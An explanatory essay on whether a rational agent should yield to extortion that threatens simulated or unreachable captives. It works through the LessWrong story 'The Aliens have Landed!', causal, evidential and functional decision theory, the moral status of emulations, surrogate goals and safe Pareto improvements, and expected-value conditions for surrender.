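# Extortion that threatens simulated or distant beings: does a rational agent have reason to give in?

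## What is the threat, and who can affect whom?

Extortion by threats to simulated or distant beings is a problem in decision theory and ethics. A threatener demands something of a target and says it will torture a group of captives if the target refuses. The captives either exist only as computer simulations or are so far away that the target can't reach them or ever be affected by what happens to them. The target must choose between making a real sacrifice for beings it will never meet and possibly allowing suffering on an enormous scale.

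*The Aliens have Landed!* (TimFreeman 2011), a comic story on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and decision-making, presents a compact version of the threat. General Thud's assistant, Fred, wakes him to say that Earth must surrender to 2,376 aliens. Each is a black sphere two inches across that does nothing except compute, and the aliens have supplied a map of where they all are. A few people had earlier copied their brain states into a computer and posted the data on the Internet. The aliens picked it up by radio telescope, made a trillion copies of these people, and will torture the copies until humanity builds death camps and marches all its citizens into them. Fred argues that surrender would give greater total utility, because Earth has only ten billion citizens and the torture is much worse than death. Thud fires him and tries to get back to sleep. In the second half,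 Fred tells an analyst about his nightmares, and the analyst gives him a list of steps for changing his own preferences.

The story stipulates some facts that would be uncertain in real life. Fred reports that humans have analysed the spheres and the aliens' engineering diagrams and know that the torture is real. The story also rules out a military solution, because the aliens promise that for every sphere humans destroy, they will build two in the outer Solar System, where nobody will find them. Thud has already crushed one sphere by squeezing it. If the trillion copies are divided equally among the spheres, each holds about 420 million, so under the aliens' threat, crushing it may add about 420 million to the number being tortured.

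### Three links

Whether the target "can affect" anyone here depends on which two parties one has in mind.

The target has no direct link to the captives and cannot free, comfort or hide them. Whatever happens to them happens through the threatener's choices. The story does not quite fit this pattern, because people can physically reach the spheres on Earth, but the promise to build replacements removes most of the influence this gives them.

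The captives cannot affect the target either. A person inside a sphere cannot call for help, return a favour or take revenge. Fred's nightmares come from videos the aliens sent him, not from the captives themselves. If the aliens had never told him about the torture, it could have gone on for ever without changing anything in his life. This lack of influence makes Thud's indifference at least intelligible, though an odd form of influence would return if the captives included copies of the target.

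Only the link from the target to the threatener varies from case to case. If the threatener sees or hears the target's answer, that answer affects what the threatener does in the ordinary causal way. If no signal from the target can reach the threatener, the threatener can only predict what the target would answer.

The phrase "beings whom the target cannot affect" covers two cases. In Fred's case, humanity cannot reach the captives, but the threatener is listening. Humanity therefore has about as much control over the captives' fate as a family has over the fate of a kidnapped relative. This control is indirect and unreliable, but familiar. In the other case, the target cannot reach the threatener either. Nothing the target does causes anything to happen to the captives. The only connection between the target's choice and their fate is that the threatener's prediction may match that choice.

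Prediction matters even in Fred's case, because a threatener makes at least two choices, whether to threaten and, after the answer, whether to carry out the threat. The aliens had to build and load the spheres before any human replied, so a reply could affect only what they did afterwards. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, describes how a threatener who predicts a refusal has no reason to threaten, while a target who predicts that the threatener will follow through is more inclined to give in.

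### How this differs from taking hostages

A threatener with one brain scan can create more simulated captives by copying a file, so the harm they can threaten is limited mainly by computing power. If threatening a million captives doesn't persuade the target, the threatener can try a trillion. A kidnapper, by contrast, has to seize, house and feed every hostage, and each one adds to the risk of capture.

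It is also hard to check that the captives exist. A kidnapped man's family can ask to hear his voice, but a film of a simulated person in pain may have no simulation behind it. To confirm that the victim is real, the target would have to inspect the computer, understand what it runs, and establish that a program of that kind suffers. If the captives are in a distant galaxy, the target has nothing to inspect. Fred is certain they exist because the author stipulates it, but anyone else could only assign their existence a probability, perhaps a very small one.

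Rescue may also be impossible. When nobody can reach the captives, often nobody can reach the threatener to punish it either. A threatener in the outer Solar System, for example, would be beyond the reach of the courts. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the prospect of retaliation, legal or otherwise, may be one of the main reasons why extortion is fairly rare in ordinary society.

The relations between the three parties would be the same if the aliens had abducted living people and taken them beyond recovery instead of simulating them. Simulation makes the threat easier to make and harder to verify, and it adds a dispute about whether the captives matter morally.

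### Extortion, expected value and credibility

The expected value of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Utility is decision theorists' term for the number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own 10,000 dollars. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but doing so costs her 500 dollars. She says she will press it unless he pays her 1,000. If Bob pays and Alice keeps her word, he still has 9,000 dollars. If he refuses, and he thinks she will press the button with probability p, his expected holding is 10,000 × (1 − p). By this calculation, paying is better if p is above one in ten. It leaves out any effect that Bob's readiness to pay may have had on Alice's decision to threaten him.

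Extortion, in the sense that matters here, is a demand that rests on a threat of harm, where the threatener would have no reason to cause the harm if it could not move the target. Alice's button fits, since pressing it brings her nothing and costs her 500 dollars. Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, gives a fuller account by laying the episode out as a sequence of moves. The threatener can leave things at their default or make a threat; the target then surrenders or resists; if the target resists, the threatener carries out the threat or lets it drop. Armstrong calls this extortion under the following conditions:

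- Surrender is the best outcome for the threatener.
- Surrender is worse for the target than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than dropping it, and worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default.

The condition on the target's loss separates extortion from hard bargaining. Traders often threaten to walk away, but a customer whose seller walks away is no worse off than before they started bargaining.

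Much then depends on what the default is, and people dispute it. In the Cuban missile crisis, one of Armstrong's examples, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. The aliens' torture is already running when Thud hears of it, so a shrewd threatener might present it as the default. Whether it is depends on why the aliens are running it. If they had been running the simulations for some purpose of their own and offered to stop in return for something, they would be proposing a trade, however repellent. But the only apparent point of the torture is to influence what humanity does, so the default is a world without it.

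These cases fit the usual definitions awkwardly because the threatened harm falls on someone other than the target. In the standard case described in *Implicit extortion*, the manipulator threatens an act that hurts both itself and the target, such as spreading rumours about the target or attacking it physically. The aliens' threat makes things worse "for the target" only if the target cares about the harm to others, so Armstrong's condition on the target's loss holds for Fred and fails for Thud, although both face the same ultimatum.

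A threat is credible when the target has good reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out after a refusal. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out normally leaves the threatener worse off. He listed four remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or be irrational or appear so. Torturing simulated captives may cost little more than the electricity, which makes the threat less implausible. It is still somewhat implausible, because the torture is of no further use to the threatener once the target has firmly and finally refused.

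The aliens have dealt with doubts about their resolve by starting the harm before anyone answered. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions this kind of partial execution as one way to show commitment. The aliens' threat is open-ended, meaning the harm continues until the target surrenders. A one-off threat would be to inflict a fixed amount of torture if the target lets a deadline pass.

### Three theories of how to choose

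Decision theorists agree that a rational agent maximises expected value, but they disagree about which probabilities to use when others have acted on predictions of what the agent will do. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box containing either a million dollars or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the transparent box behind. Should the agent take both boxes or only the opaque one?

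Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. The million is already in the box or it is not, nothing the agent does now can change that, and taking both boxes brings an extra 1,000 dollars either way. So the causal decision theorist takes both. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the rule out by dividing the facts into those the act A cannot influence, K, and those it can, C, with u for utility:

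Causal value of A = Σ_K Pr(K) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

The probabilities of the K facts are the same whichever act the agent considers. When threatened, a causal decision theorist considers what the threatener will do next if she gives in and if she refuses.

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how the world is. Its formula replaces Pr(K) with Pr(K | A), the probability of the settled facts given that one performs the act. An agent who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and an agent who takes both can expect 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so the evidential decision theorist takes one box. David Lewis complained that this amounts to managing the news. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein make a similar complaint in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). In their example, a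 trading program thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who can predict the program perfectly sends it a message asking for 100 million, and his rule for sending such messages makes paying good evidence that there is no scandal. Evidential reasoning recommends paying, even though paying cannot prevent a scandal. When a threat arrives, an evidential decision theorist considers what each answer would indicate about everything she is unsure of, including matters that are already settled.

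Policy-based decision theories tell the agent to choose the rule of response that does best over all the situations she might be in, including those in which others predict the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares defend one such theory, functional decision theory, in which the agent asks which output of her decision procedure would yield the best outcome. They compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum without exchanging any signal. If the agent's procedure yields "one box", the predictor's model of it very probably did too, so she takes one box. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the formula is the causal one with the line between K and C drawn in a different place. The prediction now counts among the things the agent can influence, because it depends on the procedure she is running.

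In updateless decision theory, a close relative, the agent chooses her rule as she would have before learning what she now knows. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that she might therefore ignore evidence that makes a particular threat more credible. When a threat arrives, a policy-based theorist compares how well each rule for answering such threats would do across all the cases in which a threatener might predict it, including the current one.

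## Why care about beings who can never affect you?

All three theories of choice take the agent's values as given. If a target does not value the captives, she has nothing to weigh against the demand, and the threat fails whichever theory she follows. *The Aliens have Landed!* uses Fred's session with his analyst, Michael, to make a case for escaping the threat this way.

### The case for indifference

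Michael gets Fred to admit that he didn't always care about simulated people. As a teenager, Fred cared only about himself, and he came to care about others as he grew up, without deciding to. Fred can find no contradiction in Thud's attitude, and he concludes that how much one values simulations is an arbitrary choice. Michael then points out that this concern gives the aliens influence over Fred. Fred agrees that he would rather they didn't have it, and Michael hands him the procedure for changing his preferences.

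The charge of arbitrariness is weaker than it seems. Fred's concern for the ten billion citizens of Earth also came with growing up, as presumably did Thud's attachment to his career and his sleep. If a value is arbitrary because its owner never chose it, nearly all values are arbitrary, and Fred has no more reason to drop his concern for beings who can never affect him than to drop any other value. Thud's position is consistent, but that gives it little support, because caring only about people born on a Tuesday would be just as consistent.

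The claim about influence is stronger. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion works well only if the threat hurts the target much more than it hurts the threatener, and threateners look for the agent they judge most vulnerable. In the Alice's button example, each dollar she gives up destroys 20 of Bob's. Fred's concern for simulated people makes him an unusually good target, because torturing them would cause him an enormous loss while the threatener pays only for some electricity.

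But this is true of caring about anyone. If the aliens had threatened to kill everyone in China, Fred would have had the same problem, and a Thud who didn't care about China would not. One reader of the story added that a rock has no problems at all. A defender of indifference replied that China is different because one can travel there and back, so events there might some day affect the rest of one's life. On this view, the reason to care about distant people is that they might affect us, so we have no such reason to care about people who never can.

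### A dying man and a dollar

Another reader tested the travel defence with the case of a paralysed man who cannot travel, doesn't want to, and knows he will die in two weeks. He can press a button that gives him one dollar now and will kill a billion people in China, horribly, after his death. If the chance of being affected is the only sane reason to care about distant people, he should press the button. The reader said that this is what people ordinarily mean by selfishness, and that "sanity" is the wrong word for it.

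The case refutes the travel defence as a claim about what people value. Almost everyone thinks the man has some reason not to press the button, even though pressing it cannot affect him. A defender might say that he is keeping a habit of concern that benefited him earlier in life, but this explains his reluctance without showing that he would be wise to overcome it.

The case doesn't show that Fred should surrender. The dying man would set off the killing himself, whereas the aliens, not Fred, do the torturing. But if someone else had set the killing in motion and the man could stop it by giving up his dollar, most people would still expect him to pay. The remaining differences are that Fred would have to give up the whole human population instead of a dollar, and that the aliens started torturing because they hoped somebody would give in. Neither gives Fred a reason to think that the captives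 don't matter.

The travel defence also has an odd consequence for simulations. A computer can send a simulated person to another computer as data, so whether a captive can ever reach Earth depends on whether the aliens agree to transmit a file. If the defence is right, the captives' suffering would become worth caring about on the day the aliens opened a data link, even though the suffering was the same as before.

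### Caring and yielding

The story has the form of a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that rejects an assumption because it leads to an absurd result. Here, the result is that humanity marches into death camps to please a few thousand spheres. One reader objected that this result follows from two assumptions, caring about far-away strangers and following a decision rule that gives in to extortion, and asked why we should give up the caring rather than the rule.

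This objection is logically sound, and Fred makes more than two assumptions. He also assumes that the captives' suffering, added together, is worse than humanity's death, and that the aliens will stop torturing once they have what they want. Rejecting any one of his assumptions would block his conclusion, so the conclusion's absurdity alone doesn't show which one to reject.

Suppose instead that the aliens physically kidnap 90 per cent of the human race and demand that the other 10 per cent kill themselves. Surrender still seems dreadful, though nobody is tempted to deny that these hostages count. This suggests that the discomfort in the original story doesn't come from the hostages being simulated. The variation removes most of the reason for blaming Fred's sympathies, but it doesn't establish that yielding is the faulty assumption, since people sometimes pay for hostages and seem right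 to do so.

One can also refuse without being indifferent to the captives or adopting a special decision rule. Another reader held that the aliens are morally responsible for what happens to the captives, and that humans should look for ways to end the suffering without acting as though they had caused it. Many people similarly think it wrong to kill an innocent person at a murderer's command, even if the murderer will otherwise kill several. Someone with this view can grieve for the captives and still refuse to build the camps. The view gives less reason to refuse when the threatener asks only for money, because handing over money wrongs nobody.

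### Heaps of pebbles

Another argument for indifference uses a deliberately silly example, a person who hates any heap with a non-prime number of pebbles. The aliens could build vast numbers of these heaps on their home planet and send her pictures. Her preference seems crazy because it leaves her open to extortion that takes them almost no effort. By the same reasoning, it would be crazy to have any preference that others can easily thwart, and the farther away something is, the more foolish it would be to care about it.

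The final step doesn't follow. How easily a preference can be thwarted is a separate matter from how far away its object is. A criminal can threaten a child in the next street more easily than a child on another continent, so if being easy to thwart were enough to make a preference foolish, parents would be foolish to love their children. The preference about pebbles looks foolish mainly because nothing seems wrong with a heap of eight pebbles, whereas there is something wrong with torture.

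The argument does show that having values exposes a person to extortion, and people sometimes rearrange what they own to reduce that exposure. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a potential target might accumulate things a threatener can't use, such as knowledge, rather than flexible resources such as money. That works because money is a means, and a person can hold her wealth in another form without giving up what she wanted it for. Fred's concern for the captives isn't a means to anything else he wants, so if he gives it up, he has nothing left to protect.

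### Would editing one's values work?

It is unclear what Fred is trying to achieve with Michael's procedure. If he wants his future preferences to be satisfied, whatever they are, he should edit them so that he prefers the universe exactly as it is. If he wants his current preferences to be satisfied, he should leave them alone, because if he stops caring about the captives, he will do nothing for them. Neither aim gives him a reason to stop caring about simulated people while still caring about everything else.

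Fred does have one present preference that might favour the edit. He thinks it wrong that a few thousand spheres should be able to destroy a species, and an indifferent humanity would be safer from them. But a humanity that cared and reliably refused to give in would be equally safe, so this preference supports the edit only if people can't reliably refuse without it.

The edit may not even stop the threats. The aliens can't be certain that Fred has really changed, and if threatening him takes almost no resources, they may try anyway on the small chance that he hasn't. Let G be what the threatener gains if the target yields, k the resources used to make the threat, and p the probability, in the threatener's estimate, that the target still cares enough to yield. The threat is worth making whenever p × G is greater than k. If G is a planet and k is a little computing time, this can hold even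 when p is tiny.

Doubts of this kind would also weaken a policy of refusing, so they don't settle which of the two is the better defence. But they do mean that the edit might give Fred peace of mind without protecting the captives. By the standards he holds before the edit, their suffering is the outcome he most wants to avoid, and afterwards he would no longer object to it.

### Can simulated people suffer?

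Whether we have reason to care about simulated people depends partly on whether they can feel. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tentatively suggest that simulated people could feel as much as anyone. They hold that mental states can arise on many kinds of physical substrate, provided the system carries out the right computations, and conclude that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also think that waking up as an emulation could count as surviving, much as a patient survives a coma.

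From there they propose two principles of non-discrimination for moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. Under the first, if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, what they are made of makes no difference to their moral status. Under the second, how such beings came into existence makes no difference either. The second principle bears directly on the aliens' captives, since a natural excuse for ignoring them is that the aliens produced them with little effort and for a bad purpose.

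The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a prominent recent critic of the premise about computation, argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He holds that brains don't divide neatly into software and hardware, and that what they do is closely tied to metabolism and to keeping a body alive. If so, a program could reproduce the pattern of a brain's activity without reproducing the experience. Similarly, the philosopher John Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench them. Bostrom and Shulman list the view in Searle's paper of that year among those they reject.

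The captives in the story are the easiest case for the defenders because they are copies of human brains, so nobody has to decide whether an alien architecture can feel. The dispute with Seth remains, and no experiment has resolved it. An emulation would report pain whichever side was right, because a faithful copy of a person says what the person would say. A cautious target would therefore assign some probability to the captives' suffering being real. How far a trillion copies can make up for a low probability depends on how outcomes should be compared. Even a target who didn't believe in simulated minds would still face the problem if the threatener held flesh-and-blood people in a distant galaxy.

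### Does distance matter?

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), by Peter Singer, contains the best-known argument that distance is morally irrelevant. Singer held that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will spoil his clothes, and that a starving stranger thousands of miles away has the same claim on him as a neighbour's child. The philosopher Frances Kamm has argued that nearness can strengthen the duty to rescue. They disagree about how much an agent must do for people at different distances, not about whether a distant person's pain is bad. Thud needs the far stronger claim that a distant person's pain isn't bad, or at least that it gives him no reason to do anything.

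Bostrom and Shulman make the same distinction between what a being is owed in itself and what a particular agent owes it. A parent has two reasons not to harm her own child: the child's moral status and their relationship. She can favour her child while accepting that other children have equal status. A general can likewise have a special duty to the people he is there to protect. That duty might entitle Thud to put Earth's citizens well ahead of the captives, but he would still have to give the captives some weight.

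Bostrom and Shulman note that on contractarian views, which derive morality from terms the parties could agree on, beings who can help or harm us may have a stronger claim to consideration. The captives can do neither, so a strict version of this view would leave them out. It would also leave out babies without relatives, most animals and people not yet born, unless its defenders found another way to include them. By contrast, theories that aim to satisfy as many preferences as possible may give great weight to distant digital minds because there could be so many of them.

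The same paper gives an example of responding to incentives without denying anyone's moral status. Bostrom and Shulman think that if someone illegally made masses of copies of a mind, society might limit the copies' political power to discourage such copying, even though the copies would matter as much as anyone else. Similarly, a target could refuse to let captives' suffering influence her decision, because she fears what threateners would do if it did, and still believe that the captives' suffering is as bad as her own.

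### Can anyone threaten a paperclip maximiser?

A version of the exposure argument compares two artificial agents. One shares human values and so hates torture. The other is a paperclip maximiser, a stock figure in writing on AI whose only goal is more paperclips. A threatener could put pressure on the first agent by torturing simulated people, but the second wouldn't mind. In a conflict between the two, the caring agent would therefore seem to have a permanent handicap.

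A threat to melt paperclips can extort a paperclip maximiser, but only if the threatener can reach clips that already exist. If she makes a new clip on her own territory and then melts it, the total is unchanged. Threatening to withhold clips she would otherwise have made is usually hard bargaining rather than extortion, because it leaves the maximiser no worse off than if the two had never met. By contrast, a threatener can create and torture a new captive using only her own materials, and an agent who cares about the captive then regards the world as worse than it was.

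The two agents differ because only one of their goals gives something negative value. If an agent's utility is the number of paperclips, it can't fall below zero, and a threatener who can't reach the existing paperclips can't lower it. The utility of an agent that disvalues suffering has no such floor, because more suffering can always be added. Caring about others doesn't by itself make an agent vulnerable, since one that valued happy people but put no negative value on misery would be as protected as the paperclip maximiser. The maximiser would lose that protection if it regarded a bent paperclip as worse than no paperclip, because a threatener could then make billions of bent ones.

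The effect of a threat depends heavily on small details of the maximiser's goal. If the maximiser values each second for which a paperclip exists, it benefits when someone makes clips and then melts them. It might even pretend to be alarmed so that the threatener makes more clips to hold for ransom, and then ask for time to consider so that the clips exist for longer.

It is less clear how much this handicap matters in bargaining. The two agents' losses have no common unit, so they can't be compared by counting hostages, and the outcome depends on how each agent expects the other to respond to a refusal. The caring agent also has an advantage, because many other agents hate torture, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that agents with shared values may band together to retaliate against threats to those values. A threatener who shares some of those values would also damage things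 she cares about by carrying out the threat. An agent that cares only about paperclips would find few such allies. However, spreading one's values to gain allies also gives threateners more reason to target those values, since more agents then hold them.

### Surrogate goals

Fred's procedure removes a value so that nobody can threaten it. Tobias Baumann, who writes on how to prevent astronomical amounts of suffering, suggests adding one instead in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018). The agent adopts a surrogate goal, an otherwise unimportant goal chosen so that threateners will target it rather than what the agent really values. His example is a goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. This goal is as arbitrary as hating non-prime heaps of pebbles, but it is useful here because nobody suffers when it is thwarted.

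Applied to threats against captives, the mechanism has several steps:

1. Before any threat arrives, the target adopts the new goal in such a way that it really governs her conduct. She now treats the making of the sphere as being about as bad as the torture of the captives.
2. She otherwise behaves as before. Nobody makes platinum spheres of that size by accident, so she has no need to spend effort on preventing them.
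3. Threateners learn of the new goal. A threatener who wants a concession can now threaten either to torture captives or to make a sphere, and the target is equally likely to yield to each. If the sphere is a little cheaper or less risky to produce, he prefers to threaten with that.
4. If the target yields, she makes the same concession as she would have made without the surrogate goal.
5. If she refuses and the threatener carries out his threat, the result is a lump of platinum.

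A small calculation shows what she gains. Let D be the cost to her of conceding and H the harm of the torture, both measured by her original values. She yields with probability q, and if she refuses, the threatener carries out the threat with probability r. Without the surrogate goal, her expected loss from each threat is

q × D + (1 − q) × r × H

With the surrogate goal, her expected loss is only q × D, because the sphere does no harm by her original values. If D is 10, H is 1,000, q is 0.6 and r is 0.5, her expected loss falls from 206 to 6. The threatener is no worse off, because he gets his concession just as often and uses slightly fewer resources to carry out his threats.

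The saving is (1 − q) × r × H, which can't be negative for any q and r, so the target doesn't have to estimate how stubborn either side will be. She saves nothing if she would always have yielded, or if a firm policy of refusing would have kept every threatener away. In the second case, though, the surrogate goal would still protect her if a threatener misjudged her.

### Safe Pareto improvements

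A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea behind surrogate goals in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). They imagine people who delegate a strategic interaction to representatives, which might be humans or computer programs. By default, each person tells her representative to do as well as possible by her own values. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the people could instead rule out some options or have the representatives pursue altered goals, so that everyone is sure to do at least as well as under the default.

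"Safe" means that this guarantee holds without any estimate of how the representatives will play. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that representatives ignore an option if another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The threat with the sphere has the same structure as the threat with the captives and differs only in what the worst outcome means, so a representative responds to both in the same way, whether that means yielding or holding out. With surrogate goals, just one party changes her instructions. This is harder to arrange than a joint change because the other party must find it worthwhile to play along without having agreed to anything.

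*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether a self-interested agent has reason to renegotiate when she has an opinion about how the other side will play. The players submit computer programs that can read one another's code. If two programs are willing to renegotiate and their default choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, both switch to one that each player likes better. Under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each always prefers to submit a program that is willing to renegotiate. Under similar conditions, each is sure of at least the lowest payoff she could get in any outcome without waste. For the target of a threat, that payoff would be roughly what she gets by giving in. The result would therefore protect her from executed threats, but she could still lose whatever she concedes.

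Another practical difficulty is that an agent's goals are hard to inspect. Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), study commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what the agent does. One kind is disarmament, a promise never to use certain options. Another is a token game, in which the parties only announce moves, having promised in advance to act in the real game according to the result. A conflict settled this way can have winners and losers without anyone getting hurt. They also show that finding such arrangements can be computationally hard, so parties might miss one that exists.

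### What can go wrong with a surrogate goal

The main danger is that the target will still act on her original values. If a threatener demands a real concession and threatens to make a sphere, she will refuse if she can, because the sphere is harmless. A threatener who foresees this will go back to threatening the captives. The surrogate goal therefore deflects threats only if she has bound herself to make real sacrifices for it. That is hard for human beings, but it may be more practicable for a designed agent or a representative with fixed instructions. Fred is too late to do it in any case, because the aliens have already loaded their spheres.

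The target must also mind the sphere enough that threateners don't ignore it, but not so much that she yields to larger demands than before, which would give threateners a more effective threat than the one she removed. A large platinum sphere is far more expensive than simulated torture, so against someone who threatens simulated torture she would do better with a surrogate goal that takes almost no resources to thwart, such as wanting nobody to compute a certain meaningless number.

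But threats may become more frequent if they are easier to make and more socially acceptable. Someone unwilling to threaten torture might be willing to make a threat about platinum. The target would also lose the allies she had when the threat was to do something everyone hates. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that most people may be indifferent to threats against rare values, and a surrogate goal is a rare value by design. With the numbers above, threats would have to become about 34 times as frequent before the target lost more than she saved. If she nearly always yields, and so saves little each time, a small increase would be enough.

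Finally, deflection works only if the threatener wants nothing but the concession. A sadist or someone retaliating for an old injury wants the torture itself and would not accept a platinum sphere in its place. The aliens in the story want only the concession, so a surrogate goal adopted early enough might have worked on them. Humanity would still have faced the demand for the death camps. The penalty for refusing would have been a platinum sphere, which humanity would have been bound to treat as seriously as the torture of a trillion people.

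## When does comparing the outcomes favour surrender?

Suppose the target cares about the captives, has adopted no surrogate goal, and has just received the threat. If she follows causal decision theory, she treats the threat as a settled fact and compares only the consequences of giving in and of refusing. Assume for now that she also ignores what other threateners will learn from her answer.

Let N be the number of captives, t the harm that the torture does to each of them over its whole course, and K the cost of surrender. She measures t and K in deaths, so one death counts as 1. Let p be the probability that the torture happens if she refuses, and q the probability that it happens if she surrenders. Her expected loss is N × t × p if she refuses and K + N × t × q if she surrenders, so surrender is better when

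N × t × (p − q) > K

In *The Aliens have Landed!*, N is a trillion and K is ten billion, one death for each citizen of Earth, so surrender is better when t × (p − q) exceeds 0.01. Fred thinks the torture is much worse than death, which puts t well above 1, and he doesn't doubt the aliens' word, which puts p − q close to 1. His value for t × (p − q) is therefore more than a hundred times the threshold. Surrender would still be better for someone who thought the torture only as bad as death, if she believed that surrendering made the torture two percentage points less likely.

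Surrender helps only if q is lower than p, so a high p is not enough. The invented figures below show how bad the torture must be for the comparison to favour surrender, given the story's N and K.

| Threatener | p | q | Surrender is better if t exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps his word | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Usually bluffs | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Often breaks his promises | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
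| Wants the torture for its own sake | 0.95 | 0.95 | no value is enough |
| Keeps his word, but has one chance in a million of holding any captives | 0.00000099 | 0.00000001 | about 10,000 |

Surrendering to the sadist would add ten billion deaths without preventing the torture. The bluffer carries out only one threat in twenty, but comparing the outcomes still favours surrendering to him even if the torture is less than half as bad as death, because there are a hundred captives for every citizen.

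### Would the torture follow a refusal?

The torture matters only if the captives can suffer, but doubt about this helps Thud little. A target who thinks an emulation has a one-in-five chance of being conscious can multiply both p and q by one fifth. If the threatener keeps his word, the gap between them is still almost 0.2, nearly twenty times the gap required to favour surrender when t is 1.

Doubt about whether the captives exist can be far larger, since someone with no captives can make the same demand as someone with a trillion. Hiller and Hasan (2023) point out in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that a demand can itself be evidence against the powers behind it, because a being with vast powers would seldom need a stranger's money. Suppose the target initially thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a stranger can simulate a trillion people. She also thinks that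 one in 100 strangers with this ability would make such a demand, compared with one in ten without it. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, hearing the demand lowers her estimate to about one in 10,000.

This argument is weaker against the aliens, who want something that only humanity can supply. Their demand is still odd, and one reader of the story asked why, if they care so much about humans marching into death camps, they don't simulate that instead. But Fred's side has examined the spheres, and such direct evidence can outweigh considerable oddity.

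Even a threatener who holds captives may not carry out his threat after a final refusal. He might carry it out to impress other targets, or because he has built a machine that does so automatically. The aliens started the torture early, which raises p because the torture will continue unless they act to end it.

### What would surrender buy?

A threatener who has got what he wanted can save computing power by stopping, and if he plans to threaten others, he has reason to show them that he spares those who surrender. Both considerations lower q. But the death camps would kill everyone on Earth who could check whether the aliens had kept their promise or punish them for breaking it. Only other potential targets could use that information, and they might never get it.

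The aliens might also keep their promise by deleting the copies. If deletion counts as a death, surrender spares each captive only the difference between torture and death, and the condition becomes N × (t − 1) × (p − q) > K. Someone who thinks the torture is no worse than death then has no reason to surrender, but Fred still does because he thinks it is much worse.

If the demand is for money or territory, the target survives to receive another demand, and the threatener still has the brain scans. Suppose each payment brings a new demand of the same size with probability f, and she always pays. Her expected cost is then K / (1 − f). If f is 0.9, this is ten times the cost of a single payment.

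Fred's figure for K also leaves out everyone who would have lived later. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses 10^80 centuries as a very loose figure for how much life humanity's descendants might have in the galaxies they can reach. If we treat a lost century of life as a death, even one chance in 10^50 of that future puts K at 10^30, far more than the trillion captives. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if people never exist. A target who thinks it is can refuse the aliens, but she then lets a tiny chance of a vast future decide the matter, and threateners can exploit that way of reasoning too.

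### Do identical copies add suffering?

The aliens made their trillion copies from a few brain scans. If they load the same scan into many spheres and give every copy the same simulated surroundings, the copies will pass through exactly the same states. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

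In Fred's case, suppose the captives are copies of five originals, and all the copies of each original suffer identically. Under unification, N is then 5, so surrender is better only if t × (p − q) exceeds two billion, which means the torture of a single captive would have to be worse than two billion deaths.

Bostrom rejects Unification, mainly because of its moral consequences. If it were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and a torturer would do no harm if an exact copy of his victim's brain state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, which Bostrom thought quite likely given the cosmological data of the time, chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did. Nobody could then cause any pain, and even the five originals would no longer count in the comparison.

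He also argues that Unification would make our measurements useless as evidence. We measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe some observers will mistakenly read 3.1. Under Duplication, the correct reading is vastly more common than the mistaken one, so our reading is evidence of the actual temperature. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once, so mistaken readings are as common as correct ones.

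The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found, imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. A surgeon swaps matching parts one at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you never cross the table at any single step, yet you finish on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whichever we call you.

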